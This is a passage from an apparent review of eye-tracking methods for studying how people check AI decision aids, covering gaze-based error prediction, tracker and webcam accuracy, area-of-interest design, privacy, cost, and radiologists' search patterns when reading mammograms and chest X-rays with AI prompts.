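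To avoid interfering with the task, a researcher can wait until it is over, then replay a screen recording with a marker showing where the person looked and ask what they were thinking. The replay can help people remember a sequence of quick looks, but it also shows them where they looked, so their answers are no longer independent of the gaze score. Someone who sees the marker on an instrument may sincerely say "I was checking the pressure" without remembering it. Asking for an account before showing the replay helps. But if the session then continues with more cases, people know what interests the researcher and may look at the raw data more.

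Ratings are easier to collect than spoken accounts, but they often don't match gaze. Nagendran and colleagues studied 19 intensive-care doctors and found no correlation between how often they fixated on an AI explanation and how useful they said it was. A study this small has a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.6 or stronger, so it could have missed a moderate one. The two measures may also differ because a clear explanation can be useful after a single glance.

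Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, compared gaze with behaviour and self-report. Thirty-five people solved spatial puzzles and received an AI's suggestion halfway through each one. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the final answer matched the suggestion, how much people said they had relied on it, and what share of their viewing time they spent on it. The AI's accuracy affected how much the first two measures varied from puzzle to puzzle, but had no significant effect on how much the gaze measure varied.

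One explanation is that people looked at the suggestion whether or not they meant to use it. Cao and colleagues note that a person might study a suggestion because they distrust it, then choose the opposite. A long look at the aid's output is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a long look at the raw data.

### Predicting errors when errors are rare

Some researchers train a model to predict from gaze whether a decision will be wrong. They often report its accuracy, the share of its predictions that turn out to be right. This figure can mislead badly when errors are rare. Suppose that people make 1,000 decisions and 950 of them are correct. A rule that always predicts "correct" is 95% accurate and catches nothing. A hypothetical gaze model that catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct decisions looks worse:

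| Method | Errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "correct" | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% |
| Gaze model | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 89.5% |

The model is far more useful despite its lower accuracy, but 95 of its 135 alarms are false. Commission errors can be even rarer. If an aid is wrong in 2% of 1,000 decisions and people follow half of its mistakes, they make 10 commission errors. The same model would catch eight of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 would be right.

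Ratwani and Trafton (2011) published enough detail in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* to make this comparison with real data. They studied people who forget the last step of a task, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. This is an omission in the everyday sense, but no aid caused it. Their model predicted the error from whether a person had looked at the button for the last step and how many fixations the person had made since the step before. Viewing time was also in the model but added little. A look at the button lowered the predicted risk about as much as nine extra fixations raised it.

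The researchers took the model from an earlier experiment, chose an alarm threshold with a second group of students, and tested it on 36 new students doing a different task. It detected 25 of the 27 errors and raised false alarms on 37 of the 365 correct actions. Its accuracy was 90%, lower than the 93% it would have scored by always predicting "no error". A better summary is the area under the curve, which was 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct action.

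Even so, only 25 of the model's 62 alarms (40%) were correct. The researchers had interrupted the students to make them forget more often. Without interruptions, students forgot the last step only 1.4% of the time. If the model caught the same share of errors and raised false alarms at the same rate without interruptions, about one alarm in nine would be correct.

The model also benefits because people normally look at a button before they press it, so a look at the button may show that the person has already remembered the last step. Ratwani and Trafton reply that some people looked at it and still forgot. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) has a similar problem. It predicted which of two AI-generated images people would prefer. A model with all the gaze measures was 75.1% accurate, and one that used only the location of the last fixation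 was 76% accurate, probably because people were looking at an image they had already chosen. In a verification study, someone who has decided to overrule the aid may likewise look back at the raw data before pressing the button. Those looks would seem to predict the decision even though they came after it.

*RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to predicting poor verification. They recorded people monitoring drones with the help of AI alarms, and built a model that identifies over-reliance and under-reliance from gaze patterns related to checking. In a second study, the model reliably detected both while people were working. Its value in a control room would depend on how often operators over-rely on the AI, because a detector that works well when over-reliance is common can produce mostly false alarms when it is rare.

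### Known people and new people

A gaze score can identify careless people without identifying their careless decisions, or the reverse. Suppose one doctor makes 8 fixations on each easy film and 12 on each hard one, and misjudges 2% of the easy films and 8% of the hard ones. Another makes 2 and 6 fixations, and misjudges 10% and 30%. If half of the films are hard, the doctor who looks more makes fewer errors overall (5% against 20%). Yet for each doctor, more fixations go with more errors, because hard films get more fixations and are misjudged more often. Using the difference between the doctors to predict errors on individual films would therefore flag each doctor's easy films instead of the hard ones.

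*What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making* found that, across almost 10,000 classifications, eye-tracking data explained 77.9% of the variation in how long a decision took but failed to predict whether it was correct. When the analysis compared people instead of single decisions, the data explained 45.9% of the variation in accuracy. But explaining variation among the people already in a study is easier than predicting how a new person will perform. For example, a regression using ten measures unrelated to accuracy would explain about a third of the variation among 30 people by chance.

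What a model's test results show depends on how researchers split the data. If they divide decisions at random into a training set and a test set, the same people appear in both. The model can then learn that someone with unusually long fixations makes many mistakes, and use that pattern to predict the same person's mistakes in the test set. This is a fair test for a system that will keep working with the same users. To test whether the model works for new users, researchers have to exclude some people's data from training entirely, as the image-preference study did.

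Cao and colleagues tested a model that predicted, halfway through a puzzle, how closely a person's final answer would match the AI's suggestion. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was about 0.19 for new puzzles from people in its training data and about 0.18 for people who were new to it. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had used all the trials to choose the model's inputs, so the tests may not have been fully independent. The strongest input was how far the person's early answers already agreed with the AI's, not gaze. The model also predicts reliance, which is harmless when the AI is right.

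Small studies can report high accuracy by luck. In *Towards Intelligent Flight Deck*, Fu, Gatsby and colleagues used gaze to predict whether people would score above or below the median in a simulated take-off. Accuracy reached 80% after 20 seconds of data, compared with 35% to 65% for always predicting the larger group. But only 17 people took part, and the researchers tried more than 50 kinds of model and reported the best. If 50 unrelated models had guessed at random, the chance of at least one classifying 14 or more of the 17 people correctly would have been about 27%. Ten participants were licensed pilots and seven were novices, so a successful model may only have learned to tell pilots from novices.

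A model fitted to one person avoids the problem of differences between people, but it has to be trained on that person's own mistakes, which can take months to collect if the aid is reliable. Somebody else would also have to check every film to find those mistakes.

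## What trackers can resolve, in the laboratory and through a webcam

If a tracker records a look as landing on the wrong panel, researchers will count a check that never happened or miss one that did. The risk depends on the device, the person's eyes, and how researchers lay out the screen and draw the areas of interest.

### Accuracy, precision and lost samples

Accuracy is how close the recorded gaze is to the true gaze, and precision is how closely repeated readings agree while the eye keeps still. In both cases a smaller number is better, so Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, prefer to speak of inaccuracy and imprecision. Researchers measure inaccuracy with the further targets that they show after calibration, by computing the angle between a target's direction **t** and the average recorded gaze direction **g**:

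inaccuracy = arccos( **g** · **t** / (|**g**| |**t**|) )

Measuring error at several targets is better than measuring it at one, because the error tends to be smaller near the centre of the screen. The average error can be half a degree even when the error is a full degree in the corner where the recommendation appears.

Two common measures of imprecision can disagree. One is based on the steps between successive samples, and the other on the distance of each sample from the average position *ḡ*:

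RMS = √[ Σ *d*(*g*ₖ₊₁, *g*ₖ)² / (*n* − 1) ]

SD = √[ Σ *d*(*g*ₖ, *ḡ*)² / *n* ]

If five readings from a still eye drift steadily from 0 to 0.4 degrees in steps of 0.1, the RMS is 0.1 degrees and the SD is 0.14. If the readings instead alternate between 0 and 0.2 degrees, the RMS is 0.2 and the SD is 0.10. A specification sheet that gives only one of these measures can make a tracker look more precise than it is. For most studies of checking, imprecision matters less than inaccuracy, because averaging the samples in a fixation removes much of the jitter but not a constant offset.

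The offset can also change during a session, known as drift, when the head moves or eye-tracking glasses slip. The pupil's apparent centre also shifts as the pupil widens or narrows, so the tracker can record an eye movement that did not occur. Nyström and colleagues cite shifts of several degrees. A doctor who turns from a dark X-ray to a bright panel of AI text will have smaller pupils when looking at the panel, so the error may differ between the two areas being compared. Calibrating in the same light as the task and showing the calibration targets again at the end both help.

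Drift causes the most error in text, where it can move a whole row of fixations onto the next line. Researchers often correct this by hand. Al Madi (2025), in *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction*, tested the practice with artificial recordings whose true positions were known. Experts corrected the distorted fixations more accurately than software did, while novices only matched the best software. The correctors also agreed closely with one another. In a study of checking, though, hand correction can bias the results, because a corrector who expects people to read the cited source may move stray fixations onto it.

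Sampling rate limits how precisely a tracker can measure timing. At 20 samples a second, the recorded start of a fixation can be up to 50 milliseconds late, compared with 1 millisecond at 1,000 samples a second. Measuring the speed of saccades takes about 200 to 300 samples a second, but 30 are enough to tell which object someone looked at.

Data loss is the share of samples in which the tracker fails to find the gaze. Blinks alone can account for about 10%. The simplest formula divides the invalid samples by all the samples received, but some trackers send nothing at all when they lose the eye. If a tracker that should deliver 100 samples a second delivers 90 valid ones and no others, that formula gives a loss of zero. Niehorster and colleagues therefore also describe a second one:

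data loss = 1 − (valid samples) / (duration × nominal sampling rate)

This gives the correct 10%. Lost samples have little effect on dwell shares if they are spread evenly over the screen. But suppose someone looks at an X-ray and a recommendation for ten seconds each. The tracker loses 5% of the samples on the X-ray and 30% of those on the recommendation, which sits at the bottom of the screen, where the eyelid covers more of the pupil. The X-ray's recorded share is then 58% instead of 50%, and the person appears to have favoured the X-ray.

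### Manufacturers' figures and independent tests

Manufacturers often somewhat overstate the accuracy of their trackers. *A new comprehensive eye-tracking test battery concurrently evaluating the Pupil Labs glasses* compared the glasses with the EyeLink 1000, a standard laboratory tracker, and collected results from earlier tests. *The Impact of Ophthalmic Lens Power and Treatments on Eye Tracking Performance* (Lacort-Beltrán, Alejandre and colleagues, 2025) measured the error of a screen-mounted Tobii tracker.

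| Tracker | Manufacturer's figure | Independent figures |
|---|---|---|
| EyeLink 1000 | under 0.5° | 0.57°, and about 0.97° in a comparison of twelve trackers |
| Pupil Labs glasses | 0.6° | 0.82° and 0.84° |
| Tobii 5L | under 15 mm for 95% of people (1.3° at 65 cm) | 1.94° (22 mm) |

The twelve-tracker comparison did not select for ideal conditions, so its figure may be closer to what an ordinary study would get. The Tobii result comes from a harsher test than normal use, because participants had one eye covered. Independent tests do not always give worse figures than manufacturers do. *The Tobii Pro Spectrum* reports average errors of 0.35 and 0.39 degrees for an EyeLink, which is within the manufacturer's limit for the EyeLink 1000. It also reports 0.47 degrees for a Tobii laboratory tracker running at 1,200 samples a second and 0.71 degrees at 600.

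Lacort-Beltrán and colleagues mainly studied how spectacles affect eye tracking. They tested 14 people with nearly normal vision, placing twelve lenses in turn in front of one eye and recalibrating the tracker for each. The median error rose from 1.94 degrees without a lens to 2.60 with a strong lens for long sight (+6 dioptres) and 2.39 with a strong one for short sight (−6). A lens with an infrared-blocking coating barely affected accuracy but cut the share of valid samples from 97.5% to 73%, because the tracker needs infrared light to detect the eye. Most other coatings did little harm.

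Many studies exclude people whose glasses have progressive lenses or certain anti-glare coatings. This can bias a sample against older people, who are more likely to need progressive lenses. A study of radiologists that excludes progressive-lens wearers may lose many of its most experienced readers.

*Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* reports that narrow eyes reduce both accuracy and precision, while downward-pointing lashes and small pupils reduce accuracy. Infrared trackers are less precise with blue eyes than with brown ones. Researchers disagree about mascara, although Nyström and colleagues mention that it can confuse the software that looks for the pupil. When groups differ in such features, the tracker can record differences in gaze that aren't real. Niehorster and colleagues describe a study of eye contact among Dutch and Japanese participants, who wore different tracking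 glasses that might also fit their noses differently. Errors ranged from 1.7 to 3.4 degrees, and a partner's eyes and mouth were less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers counted a look anywhere on the face rather than separating the two.

Screen-mounted trackers handle head movement poorly, although their marketing suggests otherwise. *What to expect from your remote eye-tracker when participants are unrestrained* tested five popular models with people in awkward positions and found that data loss and offsets varied widely between models. The Tobii trackers reported data for two eyes when only one was visible. Tracking glasses allow more movement, but on some models talking or changing expression has shifted the recorded gaze by several degrees.

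Readers of published studies often cannot tell how serious these problems were. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies, found that only seven fully reported a check of accuracy or drift, and 13 reported none. Only five gave reproducible rules for excluding people or trials.

### From degrees to pixels

An error of θ degrees covers

*n* = *D* tan θ / *p*

pixels, where *D* is the distance from eye to screen and *p* is the width of a pixel. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays that excluded some recordings because of lost data, used a distance of about 60 cm and pixels 0.233 mm wide. In this set-up one degree is about 45 pixels.

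Suppose that such a screen shows a table of laboratory values with rows 20 pixels high, a text with citation numbers 25 pixels wide on lines 20 pixels apart, and an X-ray panel 1,200 pixels wide. A person looks at the exact centre of a row or number, or evenly across the X-ray:

| Error | Pixels | Table row, vertical error | Citation number | X-ray panel, sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 22 | recorded in the next row | recorded outside the number | 2% of looks recorded outside |
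| 1° | 45 | two rows away | up to two lines away | 4% |
| 4° | 180 | nine rows away | up to nine lines away | 15% |

Even with a good laboratory tracker, researchers therefore cannot reliably determine which row of this table a person read, though they can easily determine that the person looked at the table rather than the X-ray. To distinguish between rows with errors of up to one degree, they should make each row at least 90 pixels high, so that a look at its centre is recorded inside that row.

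These errors weaken the strongest kind of gaze evidence, the absence of a look. In the earlier invented example of a small number on a crowded display, the absence of a look favoured "not checked" by 25 to 1, assuming the tracker recorded every look correctly. If the tracker records one in ten looks at the number in the wrong place, the ratio falls to less than 5 to 1, and if it misplaces three in ten, to about 2 to 1.

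### Drawing the areas

One remedy is to draw areas larger than the objects they contain. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends a margin at least as wide as the tracker's error, and cites a minimum area size of 1 to 1.5 degrees, or 45 to 67 pixels in the example above, even for accurate trackers. A much stricter recommendation is to make areas at least 3.2 degrees wide (144 pixels), so that each captures 80% of the fixations that belong to it. Hooge and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because the calculation behind it spreads fixations evenly over the area, although people tend to look near the centres of objects. The calculation also treats imprecision as if it scattered whole fixations, when each fixation is an average of many samples.

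Matsumoto and colleagues added a margin of 50 pixels, or 1.1 degrees, on every side of the box around an abnormality. Around a nodule 5 mm across on the screen, this margin widens the box from about 21 pixels to about 121, giving it some 32 times the area. The larger box captures more of the true looks at the nodule, but also more looks at the healthy lung beside it. If two panels each have a margin of one degree, they should be at least 90 pixels apart to keep the margins from overlapping.

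Another guide to an area's size is how far from an object a person can look and still recognise it. Neighbouring objects make recognition harder, especially when they are close and look similar, an effect called crowding. Hooge and colleagues suggest a simple test. One person moves a pen tip away from the object while another follows it with their eyes and says when they can no longer identify the object. They repeat this in several directions, then move the pen back towards the object. A lone warning light might be identifiable from several centimetres away, so its area could be large. One potassium value among forty similar numbers would become unidentifiable almost at once, so its area should be small, but the tracker's error may make such a small area unusable.

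No boundary is perfect, and where a researcher draws it can change the result. For example, a person might make ten fixations, with four on the recommendation, three on the table of raw data below it and three in the strip between them. If the researcher counts the strip as part of the table, the table receives 60% of the fixations. If the strip counts as part of the recommendation, the table receives 30%, and if the strip is excluded, the table receives 43% of the remaining seven. The researcher could therefore describe the same person as mainly checking the data or mainly reading the advice.

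Hooge and colleagues advise rerunning the analysis with slightly different areas of interest to see whether the conclusion holds. It often does when objects are far apart. They cite a study of faces in which viewing times stayed similar across a wide range of area sizes. They note that few researchers explain why they drew their areas as they did, and that many describe them too briefly for others to redraw them.

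Scrolling adds another step. Areas on a long page have to be fixed to the page, and the software then converts each gaze position from screen to page coordinates:

*y*(page) = *y*(screen) + *S*

Here *S* is the distance the page has scrolled, and both heights are measured from the top. If a cited passage is 1,400 pixels down the page and the reader has scrolled 900, a look at it lands 500 pixels down the screen. The clocks for the scrolling and gaze records must agree closely. If the scrolling record lags by 100 milliseconds while the page moves at 1,000 pixels a second, the computed position is off by 100 pixels, or five lines of text. It is safest to leave out gaze data recorded while the page is moving. Menus that stay in place need their own areas in screen coordinates, and anything that opens or expands changes the positions of everything below it.

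### A cheap tracker on a medical record

In a University of Pittsburgh evaluation, Visweswaran and colleagues tested an inexpensive tracker on a dense clinical screen. Intensive-care doctors viewed records from 178 patients with kidney or respiratory failure and later ticked the items that mattered. The tracker, a Tobii EyeX made for computer games, takes about 60 samples a second. It could not follow head movements, so the doctors had to keep their heads still. Each vital sign, drug or laboratory test had its own rectangle on the screen. The researchers left out the free-text notes.

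The 69% agreement between long looks and ticks overstates how well the method worked. The published percentages imply that the doctors ticked only about 32% of the items, so a rule that called every item irrelevant would have agreed with them about 68% of the time. Long looks were somewhat informative, since the doctors ticked a larger share (up to 53%) of the items identified from their gaze. But depending on the method, these included only 26% to 48% of the items they ticked.

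The method that found 48% allowed for the tracker's error by spreading each gaze position over neighbouring rectangles, in proportion to the chance that the true gaze lay in each. The equivalent method that assigned each position to one rectangle found 38%. Spreading only slightly reduced the share of picked items that the doctors had ticked, from 53% to 50%. Other researchers with crowded screens could use the same approach, although it cannot identify which single item a person looked at.

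None of these percentages measures the tracker alone, because a doctor may study a normal blood count carefully and then correctly leave it unticked. The group wanted gaze data to train software that highlights relevant items, and rough data may be good enough for that. Visweswaran and colleagues report that models trained on gaze did as well as models trained on ticks, with the details in King, Cooper and colleagues (2020), *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*. Software can average over many imperfect records, but averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one doctor checked one potassium value.

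### How a webcam estimates gaze

Webcam tracking needs no special equipment, so researchers can run it on people's own computers. Behavioural researchers most often use WebGazer, a free program that runs inside a web browser. As *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* explains, it first uses face-detection software to find the eyes in the video. A second component estimates the position of the gaze on the screen. There is no infrared lamp and hence no controlled glint to measure from, so the program has to learn how the appearance of the eyes relates to the screen. In simplified form, it describes the image of the eyes by a list of numbers **f** and estimates the horizontal gaze position as

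*g*ₓ = *b* + **w** · **f**

with a similar equation for the vertical position. It chooses the weights **w** from moments when it can assume where the person is looking, mainly mouse clicks, since people usually look at what they click. That assumption could cause trouble in a study of checking if the program keeps learning during the task. Someone who clicks "accept" while still looking at the source would teach it that the source is where the button is.

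Newer systems replace the simple equation with a neural network trained on many other people's faces, which needs only a little data from each new user. *WebEyeTrack* (2025) describes one that also estimates head position and adapts to a new person with nine or fewer calibration samples. Its error was 2.32 cm on GazeCapture, a collection of recordings from phones and tablets. That would be 2.2 degrees at 60 cm but 4.4 degrees for a phone held 30 cm away, so errors in centimetres are hard to compare between devices. Better components can also improve the older approach. Blakey, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2025), in *A study on the impact of different components*, reduced the error in the browser from 3.42 cm with WebGazer to 2.26 cm.

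Reported errors vary widely:

| System | Error | Pixels at 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| WebGazer | up to about 4° | 180 |
| Webcam system on the Labvanced platform | 1.4° | 63 |
| Noldus webcam system, vendor's test | 1.8° | 81 |
| iMotions webcam system, vendor's test | 2° or less for over half of users | 90 |

*EasyEyes* gives the WebGazer figure and adds that one study reached 1.5 degrees with an external high-resolution camera. The Labvanced result comes from *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, which recorded people with a webcam and an EyeLink at the same time, and so under laboratory conditions. When people tilted their heads, the webcam lost 2% of the data and the EyeLink lost 12%. The Noldus report and iMotions' *WebET 3.0 Validation Study* (2023) are sellers' reports on their own products, though the iMotions test took place in ordinary conditions, with 255 people around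 the world. According to iMotions' *Webcam Eye Tracking Validation Study*, the company accepts errors of up to 5.5 degrees, nearly 250 pixels in the example above, as usable.

Timing is the other weakness. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* compares WebGazer, at about 14 samples a second, with a laboratory tracker at about 430. The webcam data showed the same overall differences in how groups of people understood sentences, but 500 to 800 milliseconds later, which is long enough for the eye to make two or three fixations. Better software removes part of the problem. In *Webcam-based online eye-tracking for behavioral research*, Yang and Krajbich (2021) adjusted WebGazer's code and reduced the interval between measurements from 100–1,000 milliseconds to 20–30.

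Where people take part seems to matter less than how their gaze is measured. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* found no notable difference between tasks done in the laboratory and online. In both settings, WebGazer was less accurate at detecting short, subtle effects. A human coder judging gaze direction from the same kind of webcam video detected both large and small effects.

### Which designs a webcam supports

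A webcam suits a study with two or three large, well-separated panels, such as an AI's answer on the left and the source document on the right. With an error of 4 degrees, or 4.2 cm, neighbouring panels should be about 8.4 cm apart. A laptop screen 34 cm wide has room for two panels of 12.8 cm each, or three of 5.7 cm. If the error is 2 degrees, three panels can each be 8.5 cm wide. These errors are averages, so some participants will have larger ones. Researchers should measure each person's error and decide in advance how large an error to accept.

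Such a study could compare how much time people spend on the source when the AI expresses doubt and when it sounds certain, and could count long visits to each panel. It could not show which citation or laboratory value someone read, or whether they examined a small mark on an X-ray. Counts of quick cross-checks would be unreliable, and a half-second delay could make a look that came after the recommendation appear to come before it. For these questions, researchers can use a laboratory tracker or have people uncover parts of an image with the mouse.

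Webcam studies of people taking AI advice seem to be rare, if there are any. *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli* used WebGazer with AI-generated material, but its participants listened to sentences and clicked on the objects mentioned, and had no advice to check. The most relevant encouraging result comes from a study of online reading, cited in the article on webcams and reading, in which WebGazer data predicted when readers' minds wandered and when they misunderstood the text. People reading AI answers can also lose focus or misunderstand, so a similar study of AI advice looks feasible.

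Researchers also have to expect to lose some participants. *Improving Webcam Eye-Tracking* cites an average loss of about 13% across studies, with large differences between experiments. At that rate, a study would have to recruit about 115 people to get usable data from 100.

### Privacy

A webcam films a person's face and often their home. *WebEyeTrack* notes that developers of gaze-estimation methods often don't address privacy. Its software runs on the participant's own device, so the video isn't sent anywhere. But the gaze record can still be sensitive, since it shows what someone read and skipped.

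Eye tracking in a hospital also raises privacy problems. Researchers need to know what was on the screen at each moment, which usually means storing patients' data with the gaze record. Tracking glasses film patients and the wearer's colleagues. Visweswaran and colleagues did not release their data publicly, citing the privacy of the doctors and patients.

Their longer-term proposal was to put trackers on hospital computers and unobtrusively record what thousands of doctors view. These records could help improve the software, but an employer or a court could also use them as evidence that a doctor had not looked at a result. That conclusion could be wrong if the tracker was inexpensive and the screen was crowded. Anyone who collects such data should decide beforehand who may see individual records and how long to keep them.

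### Cost and sample size

Nyström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that trackers cost from the price of an ordinary webcam to several thousand euros. One popular small tracker, the EyeTribe, long sold for $99. In a test that Nyström and colleagues cite, trackers under $1,000 were about as accurate and precise as more expensive ones but lost more data. Within each type of tracker, the most expensive models generally perform best, according to *Eye tracking in human interaction*. A low price can be misleading if the researcher has to write the software. Support can also end immediately, as it did for SMI's trackers when Apple bought the manufacturer in 2017.

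People's time often costs more than the device. Sessions have no standard price, so these figures are only illustrative. Paying thirty doctors €100 each for an hour would cost €3,000, and paying an assistant €40 an hour for an hour and a half per session would add €1,800. If the doctors wore tracking glasses and a coder needed four hours to label each hour of video, analysis at the same hourly rate would add €4,800. Software that finds the areas of interest automatically can remove much of the labelling cost. An online study could pay 200 members of the public, none of them doctors, €4 each for twenty minutes. It would cost €800 in fees and yield about 174 usable participants after a loss of 13%.

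Studies of checking usually have small samples. Matsumoto and colleagues recorded three radiologists, and most of the gaze studies described so far had fewer than 60 participants. *Online Eye Tracking for Aphasia*, which compares web and laboratory tracking, cites an estimate that laboratory studies may need more than twice as many participants as they usually have now.

Webcam studies need even more people, because misplaced looks shrink real differences. If one group spends 60% of its time on the source and another spends 40%, and the webcam assigns a fifth of all looks to the wrong one of two panels, the recorded shares are 56% and 44%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. If the shares vary as much between people as they would without the error, detecting the smaller difference takes about 2.8 times as many participants. Recruiting more people does not correct a consistent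 offset, such as a webcam placing everyone's gaze 3 cm too far to the left, and only makes the wrong result look more certain.

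## How AI prompts change where radiologists look

Many aids for reading medical images put a mark or box, called a prompt, on suspicious places. Radiologists had such aids before modern AI, as computer-aided detection (CAD) software. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested how prompts affect search by having 47 people without medical training look for targets in noisy images. Some participants had the help of a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

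In both of their experiments, people searched less of the image when they had CAD. In the first, CAD mainly showed where a target might be. People detected more targets overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than similar targets in images without CAD. In the second, CAD helped people tell what an object was, and they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), describes an experiment by Klein and colleagues in which CAD improved performance even though people moved their eyes less and searched for a shorter time. Searching less therefore does not always lead to more misses.

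Three recent studies recorded where professionals looked. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), studied Dutch radiologists reading screening mammograms with a commercial AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action* (2026), studied readers from the British breast-screening programme and chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. Matsumoto and colleagues used chest X-rays and boxes that they had prepared themselves but presented as AI output. In all three studies, each participant read every image once with the aid and once without it.

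| | Gommers and colleagues | Taib and colleagues | Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Images | 150 mammograms, 75 with cancer | 60 mammograms, 40 with cancer | 180 chest X-rays, 120 with a nodule or mass |
| Abnormal images the aid missed | none rated low risk | 14 of 40 | 24 of 120 |
| First session | without AI | without AI | with boxes |
| Time between sessions | at least 52 days | six weeks | at least two weeks |
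| Main change in gaze with the aid | less of the breast covered, more time on lesions | slightly fewer fixations per second on cancers the AI missed | more of the lungs covered, more time on lesions |

### Measuring how much of an image a reader covers

Coverage of an image is the share of it that a reader's gaze takes in. Gommers and colleagues drew a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees around each fixation and computed

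*K* = area(*B* ∩ (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ)) / area(*B*)

where *B* is the breast in the image and *D*ᵢ is the circle around fixation *i*. Areas where circles overlap count once, so ten fixations on one spot add hardly more coverage than a single fixation.

The choice of radius has a large effect on coverage. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, each circle is about 5 cm across and has more than six times the area of the patch that people see sharply. A smaller circle would give lower coverage for the same eye movements. Coverage also depends on screen size. If a screen is half as wide and half as high, one circle covers four times as large a share of it. The Dutch radiologists' monitor was 71 cm wide and showed four views at once, and their coverage was only about a tenth. Gommers suggests that older CAD studies reported higher percentages because they used smaller monitors.

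Matsumoto and colleagues measured coverage differently. They divided the lungs into squares of 50 pixels and counted the squares that the gaze path crossed, with a margin on either side. The path includes the saccades between fixations, so a reader can "cover" a strip of lung by jumping over it. Median coverage for the three radiologists ranged from 47% to 86%. These percentages can't show whether they searched more thoroughly than the Dutch radiologists, because the two studies measured different things, so only the change within each study is informative.

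Even that change can be hard to interpret. A reader who zooms in to study a suspicious spot sees less tissue inside each circle, so closer inspection can reduce coverage. Coverage also counts a patch of plain fat the same as a patch that contains a tumour.

### Higher accuracy with a smaller search

The AI in the Dutch study placed each examination in one of four risk categories, from low to very high. Radiologists saw the category when they opened the examination, and could press a button to see marks on suspicious regions, each with a score out of 100. They rated their own suspicion on a slider and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

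The researchers used the slider ratings to compute the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a radiologist rates a random case with cancer higher than a random case without it. The average AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it, which roughly halved the share of pairs that radiologists ranked the wrong way round. For recall decisions, sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

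With AI, the radiologists' average coverage fell from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast, and 10 of the 12 covered less. They spent more time on the regions around actual lesions, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Average reading time stayed at about 30 seconds, but according to Gommers, the radiologists spent less time on cases that the AI rated low risk (20.1 seconds instead of 25.1) and more on cases that it rated medium-high (47.2 instead of 36.7).

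Gommers and colleagues concluded that the search had become more efficient. To support this, they note that experienced radiologists also tend to cover less of an image and perform better. The comparison is imperfect because experts probably skip areas they have judged from their own first impression, while a radiologist with AI may skip areas because the AI marked nothing there.

The accuracy figures cannot show whether the radiologists' search improved. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, so a radiologist who copied its scores without looking at the mammograms would have outperformed the average radiologist, with or without its help. Radiologists could have become more accurate by giving weight to the AI's risk category, even if they searched no better.

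The set of cases also left little opportunity for a narrow search to do harm, because the AI rated none of the 75 cancers low risk. It rated four intermediate, and for these the results went in the opposite direction. Radiologists recalled the women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and in 19 of 48 with it. One was a 50-year-old with a poorly defined mass in her left breast. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, but only four did with it. Four cancers are too few to establish a pattern, but they are the study's closest test of what happens when the AI rates a cancer's risk too low.

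Some of the extra second on lesions could have gone into reading the AI's output, although the researchers count it all as time on the lesion. The lesion region extended 3 degrees beyond the lesion on every side, so from 60 cm a lesion 1.5 cm across would have a region nearly 8 cm across. If the AI had found the lesion, its mark and score were also inside that region, and an eye tracker cannot separate a look at the tissue from a look at the number printed beside it. The same problem applies to the chest X-ray study, where the box itself defined the lesion area.

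The gaze data are more informative about the cancers that radiologists missed. Gommers sorts them into Kundel's three classes, with a limit of 1,000 milliseconds between recognition and decision errors. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at the lesion (search error) | 21 | 10 |
| Looked for up to a second (recognition error) | 50 | 24 |
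| Looked for more than a second (decision error) | 94 | 81 |
| All missed cancers, out of 900 readings | 165 | 115 |

Decision errors fell in number but rose from 57% to 71% of the misses, because the other two classes shrank faster. None of the changes in these shares was statistically significant. The counts are consistent with the marks drawing radiologists to lesions they would otherwise have overlooked. Most misses had little to do with how much of the image radiologists looked at, since in both sessions they had usually looked at the missed cancer for more than a second.

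### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib and colleagues chose their 60 mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 cancers and falsely marked 14 normal cases. It correctly marked the other 26 cancers and left the other six normal cases unmarked. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

On the 14 missed cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. Readers' fixation rate changed much less, from 0.47 fixations a second without AI to 0.44 with it (*p* = 0.03).

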